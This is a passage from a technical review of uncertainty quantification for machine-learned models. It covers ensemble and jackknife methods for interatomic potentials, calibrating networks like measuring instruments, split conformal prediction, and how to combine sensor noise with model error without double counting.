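Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, sampled 500 models from such a box for tungsten. The range of the models' predictions excluded 2.1% of the test energies and 3.3% of the forces. They then recalculated properties that were not in the training data, such as the energies of 13 crystal structures and several defect types. The range contained the DFT value for every property. The standard deviation of the predictions was about the right size for the energies of misplaced atoms but roughly four times too large for surface energies, where the typical error was 0.24 standard deviations.

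They also applied the method to MACE-MPA-0, a large neural network that covers most of the periodic table. They kept the network fixed, fitted a linear correction with 256 weights to its errors and calculated the box for that correction. Only 1% of the test energies fell outside the range. But MACE-MPA-0 had already been trained on the data set they used, so this doesn't test the method on unfamiliar materials.

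A comparison on silicon gives less support to any one method. Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, uses two linear models, with 223 and 5,476 weights. His main method, the jackknife, leaves out each training configuration in turn and measures how far the fitted weights move. He multiplies the resulting covariance matrix for the weights by one factor chosen from errors on held-out forces. He also tests POPS and an ordinary Bayesian distribution with its own scale factor.

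Kermode calculated 95% intervals for 20 properties of silicon. The scaled jackknife covered 17 of the DFT values with the smaller model and 15 with the larger, POPS covered 15 and 17, and the scaled Bayesian method covered 15 and 12. Twenty properties are too few to distinguish methods this close together, since 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 65% to 96%. The need for scaling is clearer, because the jackknife covered only 8 and 5 without its scaling factor. POPS needs no such factor, but its box depends on technical settings. For the smaller model, changing the regularization strength within the numerically stable range changed the spread in one energy by a factor of about 60.

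With both models, all the methods missed the same three properties, which are the energies needed to insert an extra atom into the crystal at three different positions. The models' predictions were 0.4 to 1.7 electronvolts too low. Every training example with an extra atom was a snapshot of a hot, vibrating crystal, but the properties refer to crystals at rest. Leaving out one hot snapshot hardly changes the fit, because all the others have the same bias.

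Kermode estimated this bias from the training data by plotting the errors against the amount of vibration and extending the trend to zero. The predicted errors were 1.58 electronvolts for the smaller model and 0.38 for the larger, while the actual errors were 1.18 to 1.74 for the smaller and 0.37 to 0.60 for the larger. Adding the estimate as a discrepancy term, similar to Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach, brought coverage close to 95%, although he devised the term after seeing which properties had failed.

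Another shared error comes from the training answers themselves. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of a model with an uncertainty of 5 millielectronvolts per atom, trained on DFT calculations that are themselves uncertain by 50. If the errors are independent, the total is 50.2, so reporting only the model's part would be ten times too small. (The roadmap adds that DFT errors tend to be systematic, so they often cancel when one energy is subtracted from another.)

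An ensemble can show some of this error if its members learn from different sources. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble on several kinds of quantum-mechanical calculation and calibrated it against experiments on simple materials and molecules. They found its spread useful for judging predictions of the density and structure of liquids, which were not part of the calibration. The disagreement between members would still not show any error common to all the calculations, which only the experiments could reveal.

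### Far from the training data

People often use ensemble spread to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the training data don't constrain the networks to agree on them. The spread usually grows with distance from the data, but it may grow more slowly than the error. Far enough from the data in any direction, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line. Suppose the slopes of these lines have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the ensemble. At a distance of 10, the standard deviation of the outputs is about 1. If the true relationship curves away from the lines with a second derivative of 0.2, they miss it by ½ × 0.2 × 10² = 10.

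Kermode tested his methods on unfamiliar inputs by removing all the cracks and screw dislocations (defects in which the crystal's layers form a spiral) from the training data. He then checked the forces on 6,056 atoms in the configurations he had removed. The table gives the share of true forces that fell within regions that should contain 90% of them, with the smaller model first.

| Method | Familiar configurations | Cracks and dislocations |
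|---|---|---|
| Scaled Bayesian distribution | 72%, 60% | 58%, 46% |
| POPS | 95%, 84% | 89%, 59% |
| Scaled jackknife | 79%, 88% | 76%, 91% |

The jackknife's coverage stayed roughly the same on unfamiliar configurations, while the Bayesian method's got worse. POPS still had good coverage with the smaller model but not with the larger one, even though both were trained on the same data. With the larger model, it covered only 40% to 50% of the forces around cracks.

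These are linear models with fixed features, so ensembles of neural networks may behave differently. A network learns its features from the training data, so it may give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. The last-layer formula hᵀK⁻¹h would then give both inputs nearly the same variance, even if their true answers are very different.

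## Can errors on held-out data supply the missing uncertainty?

A calibration set consists of cases with known answers that were held out from training. Subtracting the network's outputs from those answers gives the errors y − g(x) directly. These errors include any bias that all members of an ensemble share, as well as the variation between members. They also include target noise and, if the calibration inputs came from ordinary sensors, input noise.

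Suppose a laboratory tests a charge gauge on 100 cells in similar conditions. The gauge reads 1.5 points low on average, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. Adding 1.5 points to future readings removes the bias, and each corrected reading is then uncertain by about 2 points. The correction itself is uncertain by only about 2/√100 = 0.2 points, because it is the average of 100 errors.

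### Calibrating a network like an instrument

In *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025) calibrate a trained network the way a laboratory calibrates a voltmeter. They choose a series of reference values for the quantity the network estimates and give the network 30 different sets of inputs for each value. The bias at each value is the gap between the reference value and the average of the 30 outputs. They fit a straight line to the results to correct later outputs, and they derive an uncertainty for the model from the spread of the outputs. They assume that the network is flexible enough to reproduce the true relationship, but the calibration doesn't need this assumption, because misspecification would also cause errors on the reference cases.

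They first tried this on an electrical circuit with an exact formula. The network estimates an unknown resistance between 100 and 5,000 ohms from three known resistances and two voltages. The target uncertainty was 1%. The first network's calibration results were too close to that limit, so they trained a second network on far more data.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for training and validation | 5,000 | 490,000 |
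| Different resistances among them | 50 | 4,900 |
| Root-mean-square error | 84 ohms | 17 ohms |
| Compatible with the formula for a real 1,100-ohm resistor | No | Yes |

The second network's model uncertainty was also smaller than the uncertainty from its inputs. Here the extra examples came from the formula, but with most real instruments each one would require another measurement.

In metrology, two results are compatible if their difference is no larger than their uncertainties can explain. The first network's result failed this test even after the correction for bias, which suggests that its stated uncertainty was too small.

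### Adding the measured error by nested sampling

More data doesn't always make model error negligible. For such cases, Angrisani and colleagues proposed a two-stage calculation in 2026:

1. Draw many possible sets of true inputs and run each one through the network, as in ordinary Monte Carlo sampling.
2. For each output, look up the model uncertainty in the calibration results and draw several values from a normal distribution with that spread.

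The pooled values give a mean, a standard deviation and the shortest interval that contains 95% of them.

They applied this to a power plant with gas and steam turbines. A small network estimates the plant's electrical output from air temperature, air pressure, humidity and condenser vacuum. For one set of readings it gave 451.0 megawatts (MW), with an uncertainty of 1.5 MW from the inputs and 0.6 MW from the model.

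| Method | Standard uncertainty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise alone | 1.5 MW | 448.3 to 453.4 MW |
| Adding the two variances and assuming a normal distribution | 1.7 MW | 447.8 to 454.4 MW |
| Nested sampling | 1.7 MW | 448.0 to 454.1 MW |

(The rounded parts give 1.6 rather than 1.7.) Nested sampling gives a slightly narrower interval than the normal distribution because it uses the actual shape of the distribution. For the battery network described earlier, the three intervals were 83.5% to 88.1%, 83.0% to 88.6% and 83.5% to 88.4%. Nested sampling could take less than a second for the power plant and took 5 to 10 minutes for the larger battery network.

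### Is 0.6 MW the error of one estimate?

The power plant network had a root-mean-square error of 4.7 MW, almost eight times the 0.6 MW that the calculation assigns to the model. If individual outputs varied by only 0.6 MW around their average, nearly all of the 4.7 MW would have to be bias.

The 0.6 MW figure is more likely the uncertainty of an average. The 2025 paper by Angrisani and colleagues defines the model uncertainty as "the dispersion of the prediction mean", while their 2026 paper refers to "the dispersion of the predictions". If 30 outputs have independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is that of a single output divided by √30, or about 5.5. Both papers call the calculation a type A evaluation, the GUM's term for estimating uncertainty statistically from repeated observations. For an average, this normally means dividing the standard deviation of the observations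 by √n.

The wording is ambiguous, but the resistance results support the same reading. The first network's calibration uncertainties approached 1%, yet its root-mean-square error was 84 ohms, which is 1.7% of the largest resistance and a higher percentage of the smaller ones. Bias could explain some of the difference.

If 0.6 MW does describe an average of 30 outputs, the figure for one output is 0.6 × √30 ≈ 3.3 MW. An operator has a single output from a single set of readings, so the 3.3 MW figure applies.

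Some of the 4.7 MW also comes from input noise rather than model error. To imitate imperfect sensors, Angrisani and colleagues added 5% noise to every input before training and calibration. For air pressure, 5% is about 50 millibars, more than the data set's entire 40-millibar range, so the network could learn almost nothing from the pressure.

The 2025 paper allows an estimate of how much this noise matters. The mean squared error was 31.1 MW² with 10% noise and 21.8 MW² with 5%. If the noise contributes in proportion to its variance, it accounts for 3.1 MW² of the 21.8 MW². The remaining 18.7 MW² corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 4.3 MW. The estimate is rough because the two networks differed in size, and because a network trained on noisier inputs learns to rely on them less.

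The total uncertainty then depends on which figure one combines with the 1.5 MW from the inputs.

| Figure for the model | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.6 MW, as published | 1.7 MW |
| 3.3 MW, if 0.6 MW describes an average of 30 | 3.6 MW |
| 4.3 MW, the error with the added noise roughly removed | 4.6 MW |
| 4.7 MW, the whole root-mean-square error | 4.9 MW |

The total could therefore be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.9 MW, though values above about 3.6 MW are more plausible. The 3.3 MW figure may still include some of the added noise, and the 4.3 and 4.7 MW figures are averages over all conditions, so the error near 451 MW could be smaller. If the errors are normal, the nested-sampling interval has a coverage of about 60% for a total of 3.6 MW and about 49% for a total of 4.6 MW. The same correction would raise the battery network's model uncertainty from 0.3 to 1.6 points, and its total from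 1.5 to about 2.2 points.

The calibration also groups outputs by the true value, but a user knows only the output. In the 2025 power plant test with 10% noise, most outputs fell between 440 and 470 MW while the true values ran from about 430 to 475, so the network seemed biased at both ends. Even the best possible network shows this pattern when its inputs don't fully determine the answer. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 15 MW, and the true values differ from them by independent errors of 5 MW. When the true value is 20 MW above the mean, the output averages only 18 MW above it. Stretching the outputs to remove this apparent bias would raise the typical error from 5 to 5.3 MW. Grouping the calibration cases by output avoids the problem.

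### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns held-out errors into an interval without assuming that the errors are normally distributed or have a mean of zero. It starts with a measure of uncertainty u(x) that one can calculate for any reading, such as the propagated standard deviation.

1. For each of the n calibration cases, calculate the score |y − g(x)| / u(x).
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
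3. Multiply the desired coverage by n + 1 and round up to get k. Call the k-th smallest score q.
4. For a new reading, report g(x) ± q u(x).

Suppose nine battery cells have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is 2.4. A new reading with a propagated standard deviation of 1.2 points gets an interval of ±2.9 points. If the errors were normal and came from input noise alone, q would be about 1.3, so calibration nearly doubles the interval's width. For 95% coverage, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases.

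The coverage guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. The new cell's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This holds even if the network is badly trained, although its intervals will then be wide.

The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. The standard deviation of long-run coverage across calibration sets would be about 12 percentage points with nine calibration cells and about 1.3 points with 999.

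The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If one trip in ten takes place on a freezing morning, a gauge with 68% coverage on those trips and 98% on the rest still meets a 95% target. One remedy is to calculate a separate q for each group of cases, such as cold and warm trips, but each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own.

### Choosing what to divide by

According to the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), conformal intervals are always statistically valid, but their usefulness depends mainly on the choice of score. If u is constant, every reading gets an interval of the same width.

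Dividing held-out errors by the propagated uncertainty alone can be worse than dividing them by a constant. Suppose model error has a standard deviation of 0.4 everywhere, and the propagated standard deviation is 0.3 for half the cases and 0.1 for the other half. If the two kinds of error are independent, the total standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.41.

| Choice of u | Half-width and coverage, noisier half | Half-width and coverage, less noisy half |
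|---|---|---|
| Propagated uncertainty | 2.03, 100% | 0.68, 90% |
| Constant | 0.90, 93% | 0.90, 97% |
| Propagated uncertainty and model error | 0.98, 95% | 0.81, 95% |

Multiplying the propagated uncertainty by q can't correct for a missing error that doesn't grow with the input noise. Where the network is flat, the propagated uncertainty is zero, so the interval has zero width for any finite q.

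Other measures of difficulty can replace it. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) divides errors in predicted radiotherapy doses by the spread of a deep ensemble. *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation* (2026) suggests training a second model on the sizes of the first model's errors.

### Networks that predict another network's error

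*Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne, 2026) trained networks to predict the errors of an existing network for nuclear reactors. The existing network takes the amounts of 90 nuclides in the fuel and estimates 2,880 ratios. Each ratio measures how much the surrounding material changes the chance that neutrons in a given energy range react with a given nuclide, an effect called self-shielding. The training answers came from 10,000 random simulations with known noise.

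The error-predicting network reads the 512 values in the existing network's last hidden layer, whose weights stay fixed. For each ratio it gives a model variance d², and training minimizes the average of

(y − g)² / (2(d² + t²)) + ½ ln(d² + t²),

where t² is the known variance of the simulation noise. This is the formula for a learned noise output from the previous section, with v replaced by d² + t². Because t² is known here, d² tends towards the squared model error alone, including any bias.

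Nichols and colleagues tested five versions of the existing network, with average errors from about 1% down to 0.1%. To check the predicted errors, they divided the actual errors by the predicted total standard deviation, which should give values with a standard deviation of 1. Where model error was larger than simulation noise, this standard deviation was between 1.02 and 1.08. Where the noise was larger, it was 0.93 for the least accurate network and 0.43 for the most accurate, so the predicted totals were too large by a factor of up to about 2.3. They trace the overestimate to the simulation software, which treats two correlated quantities as independent, so its noise estimates are too large. For the most accurate network, noise exceeded model error in 95% of the cases.

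They then used the total as u in conformal prediction, with 1,500 simulations held out for validation and calibration. The table gives average widths of 99% intervals for the ratios.

| Separate q for each | Existing network's error | Constant u | Predicted error as u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of self-shielding | 1% | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Level of self-shielding | 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Output | 1% | 0.045 | 0.042 |
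| Output | 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.0057 |

When the groups were levels of self-shielding, predicting the error more than halved the interval widths. But giving each of the 2,880 outputs its own q achieved most of that reduction without an error-predicting network. For the most accurate network, separate q values gave narrower intervals than error prediction with the self-shielding groups. Error prediction therefore added little once the calibration accounted for some outputs being harder than others.

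Error prediction reduced the worst misses of the less accurate networks. With self-shielding groups, the largest error of the 1% network fell from 18.3 times the interval's half-width to 2.6 times. For the 0.1% network, it rose from 83 times to 86 times. A 99% interval can contain the true value in 99% of cases and still miss by that much in the other 1%.

### Noisy inputs and new sensors

If the sensors are equally noisy during calibration and use, conformal prediction needs no separate model of input noise. The calibration errors already include the effect of that noise, so adding the uncertainty propagated from the inputs to the interval would count the noise twice.

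The guarantee fails if the noise changes. In the earlier example, the true slope is 2 and the target noise is 0.1. If the model error varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.4, calibration with a sensor noise of 0.05 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.83. If someone then installs a cheaper sensor with a noise of 0.20, the coverage of that interval falls to about 85%. Intervals calibrated with a laboratory's best instruments can therefore be too narrow in the field.

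When the noise level of each reading is roughly known, one can adjust for it. Giertych, Williams and Ghosh (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Astronomy Data with Measurement Error*, estimate the masses of planets outside the solar system from their radii, which astronomers measure with differing precision. They divide each squared error by

natural scatter + variance of the mass measurement + slope² × variance of the radius measurement.

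The last term is the propagated variance from the linear rule, and the first two keep the total above zero when the radius is exact. After this scaling, the errors are approximately exchangeable if their distributions have the same shape. In simulations where the input noise was about a quarter of the input's value, the intervals reached their intended coverage. The method uses a fitted curve instead of a neural network, and an error in the slope would also affect the scaling.

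One can also prepare for changes without knowing their exact form. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, let every case move by up to a distance ε and let a share ρ of cases change in any way at all. If L is the steepest slope of the score, the interval needs

q = (score at the 1 − α + ρ quantile) + Lε,

where 1 − α is the desired coverage.

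Suppose a battery gauge's calibration errors are normally distributed, with 95% of them within ±3.0 points and 97% within ±3.3. Its output changes by at most 0.3 points per millivolt, its voltage readings may shift by up to 4 millivolts, and 2% of cases may change arbitrarily. To guarantee 95% coverage, the interval must widen from ±3.0 to ±4.5 points (3.3 + 0.3 × 4). If it stayed at ±3.0, coverage could fall to about 74%.

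This protection makes the interval wider because it assumes that every shift increases the error. It also requires a limit on the size of the noise. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so the rare shifts beyond the chosen limit have to count towards ρ. If ρ reaches 5%, the formula gives no useful 95% interval, because the changed cases alone could account for all the misses that the interval allows.

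Measuring the change doesn't fully solve the problem when the measurements are noisy. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) derives the coverage lost when someone adapts an interval to a new population using a limited number of noisy measurements from it. Coverage stays below the target even with unlimited calibration data from the original population. In one example, a 90% interval had coverage of about 84%.

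Noise in the calibration answers usually has the opposite effect. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) explains that noise which spreads out the recorded answers makes the intervals wider than the true answers require. If a gauge's own errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and those of the laboratory's reference meter have a standard deviation of 2 points, the calibration errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A 95% interval based on them contains the true charge about 99.9% of the time.

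### Conditions outside the calibration data

Other conditions can change even when the sensors stay the same. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested such a change on networks that imitate simulations of air flowing over cars. They trained the networks only on fastbacks, cars whose roofs slope down to the tail. They then used 100 other fastbacks to choose a scaling factor for each output's stated standard deviations. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals on new cars. The Gaussian process method also includes a learned variance for the remaining errors.

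| Method | Fastbacks, unscaled | Fastbacks, scaled | Notchbacks, scaled | Estates, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Scaling corrected the coverage on fastbacks, and most of the improvement carried over to the other body styles. On estates, however, the ensemble's pressure errors were 35% larger than on fastbacks, while its stated uncertainty for pressure was only 11% larger. Average coverage held up partly because the average also includes three friction outputs, whose errors grew much less.

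Scaling failed badly in a test on aircraft wing sections. The networks and the scaling factors were fitted to cases in which the wing met the air at angles between about −2.5° and 12.5°, and the test angles extended up to about 2.5° beyond either end. Tangsali and colleagues divided each error by its stated standard deviation and took the root-mean-square of the results. This figure should be 1, but it was 4.7 for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. Dropout's figure was lower because its network was already inaccurate within the familiar range and its errors grew less outside it, so the lower figure doesn't show that dropout is the better method.

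A scaling factor multiplies the uncertainty equally for familiar and unfamiliar cases, so it can't help when the errors grow faster than the stated uncertainty. For the Gaussian process, the stated uncertainty grew by a factor only 0.7 times as large as the errors did. That alone would raise the figure to about 1.4, so much of the 4.7 probably comes from places where the network was wrong but its stated uncertainty stayed small.

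The uncertainties were more useful as a warning that a case was unfamiliar. A random case from outside the range of angles had a higher average uncertainty than a random familiar case 85% of the time with the Gaussian process and 77% of the time with dropout. On the cars, none of the methods could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks by their uncertainty. A warning doesn't give the size of the error, and estimating that requires labelled cases from the new conditions. Nineteen such cases are enough for a 95% conformal interval, although its width then depends entirely on the worst of them.

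## How can input noise and model error be combined without double counting?

Without labelled cases from the conditions of use, one has to build the total uncertainty from parts, usually the propagated input uncertainty and an estimate of model error, such as an ensemble's spread. Adding them can give the wrong total because the effect of input noise depends on the network's slope, which is itself uncertain, and because the estimate of model error may already include the effect of input noise.

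### An input term, a weight term and an interaction

Suppose the true input z and the weights w are both uncertain, and independent of each other. The variance of the output then has three parts:

- The input term is the variance over z, after averaging the output over w.
- The weight term is the variance over w, after averaging the output over z.
- The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises because different weights respond differently to the same input noise.

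Suppose a network computes az + c. After training, its slope a is 1.5 ± 0.3 and its offset c is 0 ± 0.2, and a sensor measures its input z as 1 ± 0.2. Each ± is a standard deviation, and the three errors are independent.

| Term | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.5² × 0.2² | 0.09 |
| Weight | 1² × 0.3² + 0.2² | 0.13 |
| Interaction | 0.3² × 0.2² | 0.0036 |

The total is 0.2236, a standard deviation of 0.47.

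The law of total variance gives the same total in two terms, and one can apply it in either order:

average over w of the variance over z + variance over w of the average over z = 0.0936 + 0.13

average over z of the variance over w + variance over z of the average over w = 0.1336 + 0.09

In each line, the term that is an average of variances includes the interaction. Adding these two terms gives 0.0936 + 0.1336 = 0.2272, which counts the interaction twice.

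The general formula in the section on the perfect-model assumption also includes a term for the covariance between the output and the model error. That term averages to zero here because the true slope is as likely to be above 1.5 as below it. It no longer averages to zero if the learned slope is systematically wrong, and noise in the training inputs causes that kind of error.

### When the variances can simply be added

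Bigi and colleagues state that one can add the variances from the inputs and the model if inputs and weights are uncorrelated. This is true to a first approximation. In the example, inputs and weights are uncorrelated, and the summed variance of 0.22 gives a standard deviation that is less than 1% too small.

The sum is also accurate only if the plausible networks have similar slopes. For a straight line, the ratio of the interaction to the input term is the squared relative uncertainty of the slope, here (0.3/1.5)² = 4%. If the slope were 0.3 ± 0.3, the interaction would be as large as the input term. If it were 0 ± 0.3, the input term would be zero and the interaction would be the only effect of the input noise. This can happen when an ensemble's average output is flat but its members slope in different directions.

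Errors in the inputs and weights are usually uncorrelated, because today's sensor error did not affect the training. A constant offset is an exception. Suppose a voltmeter that reads 4 millivolts high supplied the training data and now supplies the inputs. The network was trained on readings with the same offset, so the offset causes no error in its output. Adding separate variances for the offset's effects on the weights and on the input would count the offset twice, even though the two effects cancel.

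Even a correct sum covers only the model error that the variation in the weights represents. An ensemble's shared bias is still missing.

### Sampling inputs and weights together

Nested sampling needs no linear approximation. Martin and Elster give a version with these steps:

1. Draw L possible true inputs from the distribution around the reading.
2. Draw K sets of weights, or take the K members of an ensemble.
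3. Run every input through every network, which gives L × K outputs.
4. Report the mean and standard deviation of all the outputs.

(As printed, their formula for the standard deviation divides by LK − 1 after taking the square root instead of before. With 1,000 outputs, that would make the result about 32 times too small.)

The same outputs also give the three terms. Averaging each network's outputs over the inputs gives K averages, whose variance estimates the weight term. Averaging the outputs for each input over the networks gives L averages, whose variance estimates the input term. The remaining variance is the interaction. Every network should receive the same L inputs. Otherwise the K averages also differ because of the inputs, and the weight term includes some input noise.

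Running 100 sampled inputs through each of 20 sets of weights takes 2,000 runs per reading. With only five ensemble members, the estimated standard deviation of the weight term is uncertain by about 35%, however many inputs one draws. If new weights are easy to draw, as with dropout, and only the total uncertainty matters, one can draw a fresh input and fresh weights for every run. About a thousand runs are then enough, as in ordinary Monte Carlo sampling.

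The exact formulas of Thompson and McCrory can replace the sampling over inputs for networks with a single hidden layer. They give the mean and variance for one fixed network, so one could apply them to each of K networks, average the variances and add the variance of the means. This would need K evaluations instead of L × K. Some simpler models need no sampling. *Analytical results for combined data and model uncertainty for machine learning regression* (Thompson, 2025) extends his earlier results for fixed models and derives the combined mean and variance for several models, including linear regression and Gaussian processes. Its example is estimating the health of lithium-ion cells from their impedance.

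### Twenty runs with dropout

Robots need an answer within a fraction of a second. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, therefore carried the sensor noise through the network with the moment-matching shortcut that keeps each unit's variance and drops the covariances. They did this 20 times with different units switched off. Each run t gives a mean output μₜ and a propagated variance vₜ, and

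total variance = average of the vₜ + variance of the μₜ.

For the network az + c, this would be 0.0936 + 0.13, with the interaction counted in the input part. The method processed about 10 images per second.

Loquercio and colleagues argue that their model term should grow with sensor noise, because it is the spread of mean outputs that already take the noise into account. That growth depends on the network being nonlinear. For the linear network az + c, noise doesn't change the mean output of any run, so the spread stays at 0.13 however noisy the sensor is.

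Their way of choosing the dropout rate partly protects against double counting. They try 20 rates on the trained network and keep the one whose total variance best fits the actual errors. If the propagated variance already accounts for most of the error, the best rate will be low. The protection is imperfect because their formula uses errors on the training data, which can be smaller than errors on new data. Their derivation also assumes that the recorded answers are nearly free of noise, so any noise in them ends up in the dropout variance.

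Four methods were compared using the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The learned-noise method combines dropout with a second output for the noise variance.

| Task | Dropout alone | Input noise alone | Dropout and learned noise | Dropout and input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | −0.72 | −0.89 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Predicting an object's motion | 6.96 | 5.74 | 5.28 | 4.07 |
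| Recognizing objects | 4.79 | 15.2 | did not converge | 2.65 |

Combining the two sources scored better than either alone on all three tasks, but on steering the learned noise output scored slightly better than the combination, without any information about the camera. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding the second source, because the methods differ in how they train the network. The paper's headline improvement of 23% "in accuracy" appears to be the fall from 5.28 to 4.07. A percentage change in a log-likelihood means little, because changing the units of the output would change the percentage.

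In a further test, a simulated drone used a network to correct its flight model, but ignored the correction when the total uncertainty was more than five times its usual level. This reduced the tracking error by 2% on a circular path and 8% on a figure of eight.

### Does input noise become epistemic?

*Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) combines several ways of varying the weights with two ways of carrying input noise through the network, the linear rule and Monte Carlo sampling. With M sets of weights, the linear rule takes about M runs of the network, while sampling N inputs takes N × M.

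They tested both sampling and the linear rule on "two moons", an artificial problem in which a network separates points in two interlocking crescents. The training inputs had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the test noise rose from 0.25 to 1.0. They expected the estimate of input uncertainty to rise with the noise and the epistemic estimate to rise less. The input estimate did rise with sampling, but with the linear rule it barely changed, while the epistemic estimate rose.

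Judging by the formulas, the linear version seems to swap the two labels, although the paper doesn't give this explanation. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues define input uncertainty as the variance of the mean outputs and epistemic uncertainty as the average of the variances. The sampling version has one mean for each sampled input, so the variance of the means is the input term. The linear version doesn't sample inputs. It gives one mean and one propagated variance J S Jᵀ for each set of weights, so the variance of the means is the weight term, and the average of the variances is the input term plus the interaction.

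For az + c, doubling the sensor noise from 0.2 to 0.4 would leave the figure labelled "input" at 0.13 and raise the one labelled "epistemic" from 0.09 to 0.37, which is the pattern they found.

They conclude that input noise becomes epistemic uncertainty when it passes through a network. The two-moons test doesn't support this conclusion if the labels are swapped. The conclusion also conflicts with the usual meaning of "epistemic". If unlimited data fixed a at exactly 1.5 and c at exactly 0, sensor noise would still contribute a variance of 0.09, and only a better sensor could reduce it. The interaction is harder to classify because either more data or a better sensor would shrink it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues more generally that two labels are too few for all the distinct quantities researchers care about.

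Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues also prefer the linear version because its boundary between the two classes stayed clear at high noise, while the sampled version's boundary lost its shape. But the linear version takes its prediction from the network's output at the reading, whatever the stated noise, so its boundary would stay clear even if its uncertainty were wrong.

### Adding uncertainty inside the network

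Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, need only one run and don't vary the weights. They treat the function that each unit applies, such as a ReLU, as a Gaussian process whose mean is the original function. The network's predictions therefore stay the same, but each unit gains a variance that grows as the layer's values move away from those seen in training. The variance of a unit's output is

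distance-based variance + (slope of the unit)² × incoming variance + noise variance.

This resembles the Kalman filter's prediction step, with a process noise covariance Q that depends on the input. If a unit has a slope of 1, an incoming variance of 0.04 and a distance-based variance of 0.01, its output has a variance of 0.05 before any noise is added. A ReLU that is off has a slope of zero, so it passes on none of the incoming variance, but it keeps the distance-based part. The total variance can therefore be above zero where the network is flat.

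The incoming variance in the formula comes from earlier layers, but sensor noise could enter in the same way. The method ignores covariances between units, and it has no interaction term because it treats every slope as known.

Bergna and colleagues set the size of the distance-based variance from the spread of the network's own values, without using any correct answers, so it doesn't measure model error. For regression, they then train a separate noise output on the errors, with the distance-based variance already included in the total variance. The noise output therefore only has to account for the remaining error, which avoids counting the same error twice.

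On three large regression data sets, the method had a lower (better) negative log-likelihood than an ensemble (4.95 against 5.05, 3.47 against 3.64 and 3.11 against 3.63). It took 2.05 seconds on a digit-recognition test set, compared with 1.24 for the plain network and 11.9 for an ensemble. These tests didn't use a known sensor noise, so they don't show how well the method combines sensor noise with model error.

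| Method | Source of the model term | Where the interaction goes | Runs per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested sampling | Any set of sampled weights | Can be separated | L × K |
| Loquercio and colleagues | Dropout | Input part | 20 |
| Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, linear version | Dropout, ensembles and others | With the input term, labelled "epistemic" | M |
| Bergna and colleagues | Distance from the training data | Left out | 1 |

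### Networks trained on noisy readings

So far, the model term has contained no input noise. When the training inputs come from noisy sensors, it does include some, because the sensors' errors cause part of the network's error on those inputs.

Suppose the true relationship is a straight line with slope 2, the true inputs have variance 1, and the sensor noise and target noise have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. A network trained on the noisy readings learns a slope of 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, by the formula from the first section. Given a reading, the true input still has a variance of 0.2. The network's errors therefore have a variance of 2² × 0.2 + 0.1² = 0.81, of which 0.80 comes from the sensor noise, and a standard deviation of 0.90.

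A learned noise output, or a held-out test with the same sensor, would correctly give a total standard deviation of 0.90. If someone then propagates the sensor noise and adds it again, the extra variance is (1.6 × 0.5)² = 0.64, and the total standard deviation becomes √1.45 = 1.20. The 95% interval is then a third too wide and contains the answer about 99% of the time.

*DeepUQ*, which compares ensembles with deep evidential regression, shows that learned noise estimates include the effect of input noise. The researchers added three levels of noise to the inputs or the targets. The predicted aleatoric uncertainty rose with the added noise in every experiment, although it often didn't match the true value.

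Double counting can also happen with measured errors. In the power-plant example, Angrisani and colleagues combined the input uncertainty with a model uncertainty that may already include some of it.

### Changing the sensor

The flattened slope also matters when the sensor changes. Averaged over all cases, the sensor noise is independent of the true input, so the network's squared error is its squared error at the true input plus the propagated variance. At the true input, the network's slope is 0.4 too shallow, which gives 0.4² × 1 + 0.1² = 0.17. A sensor with noise s therefore gives

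average squared error = 0.17 + 1.6² s².

With s = 0.5, this is 0.17 + 0.64 = 0.81, as before. To adapt a measured error to a new sensor, one can subtract the old propagated variance and add the new one. If s rises to 1, the variance becomes 0.81 − 0.64 + 2.56 = 2.73, which gives a standard deviation of 1.65.

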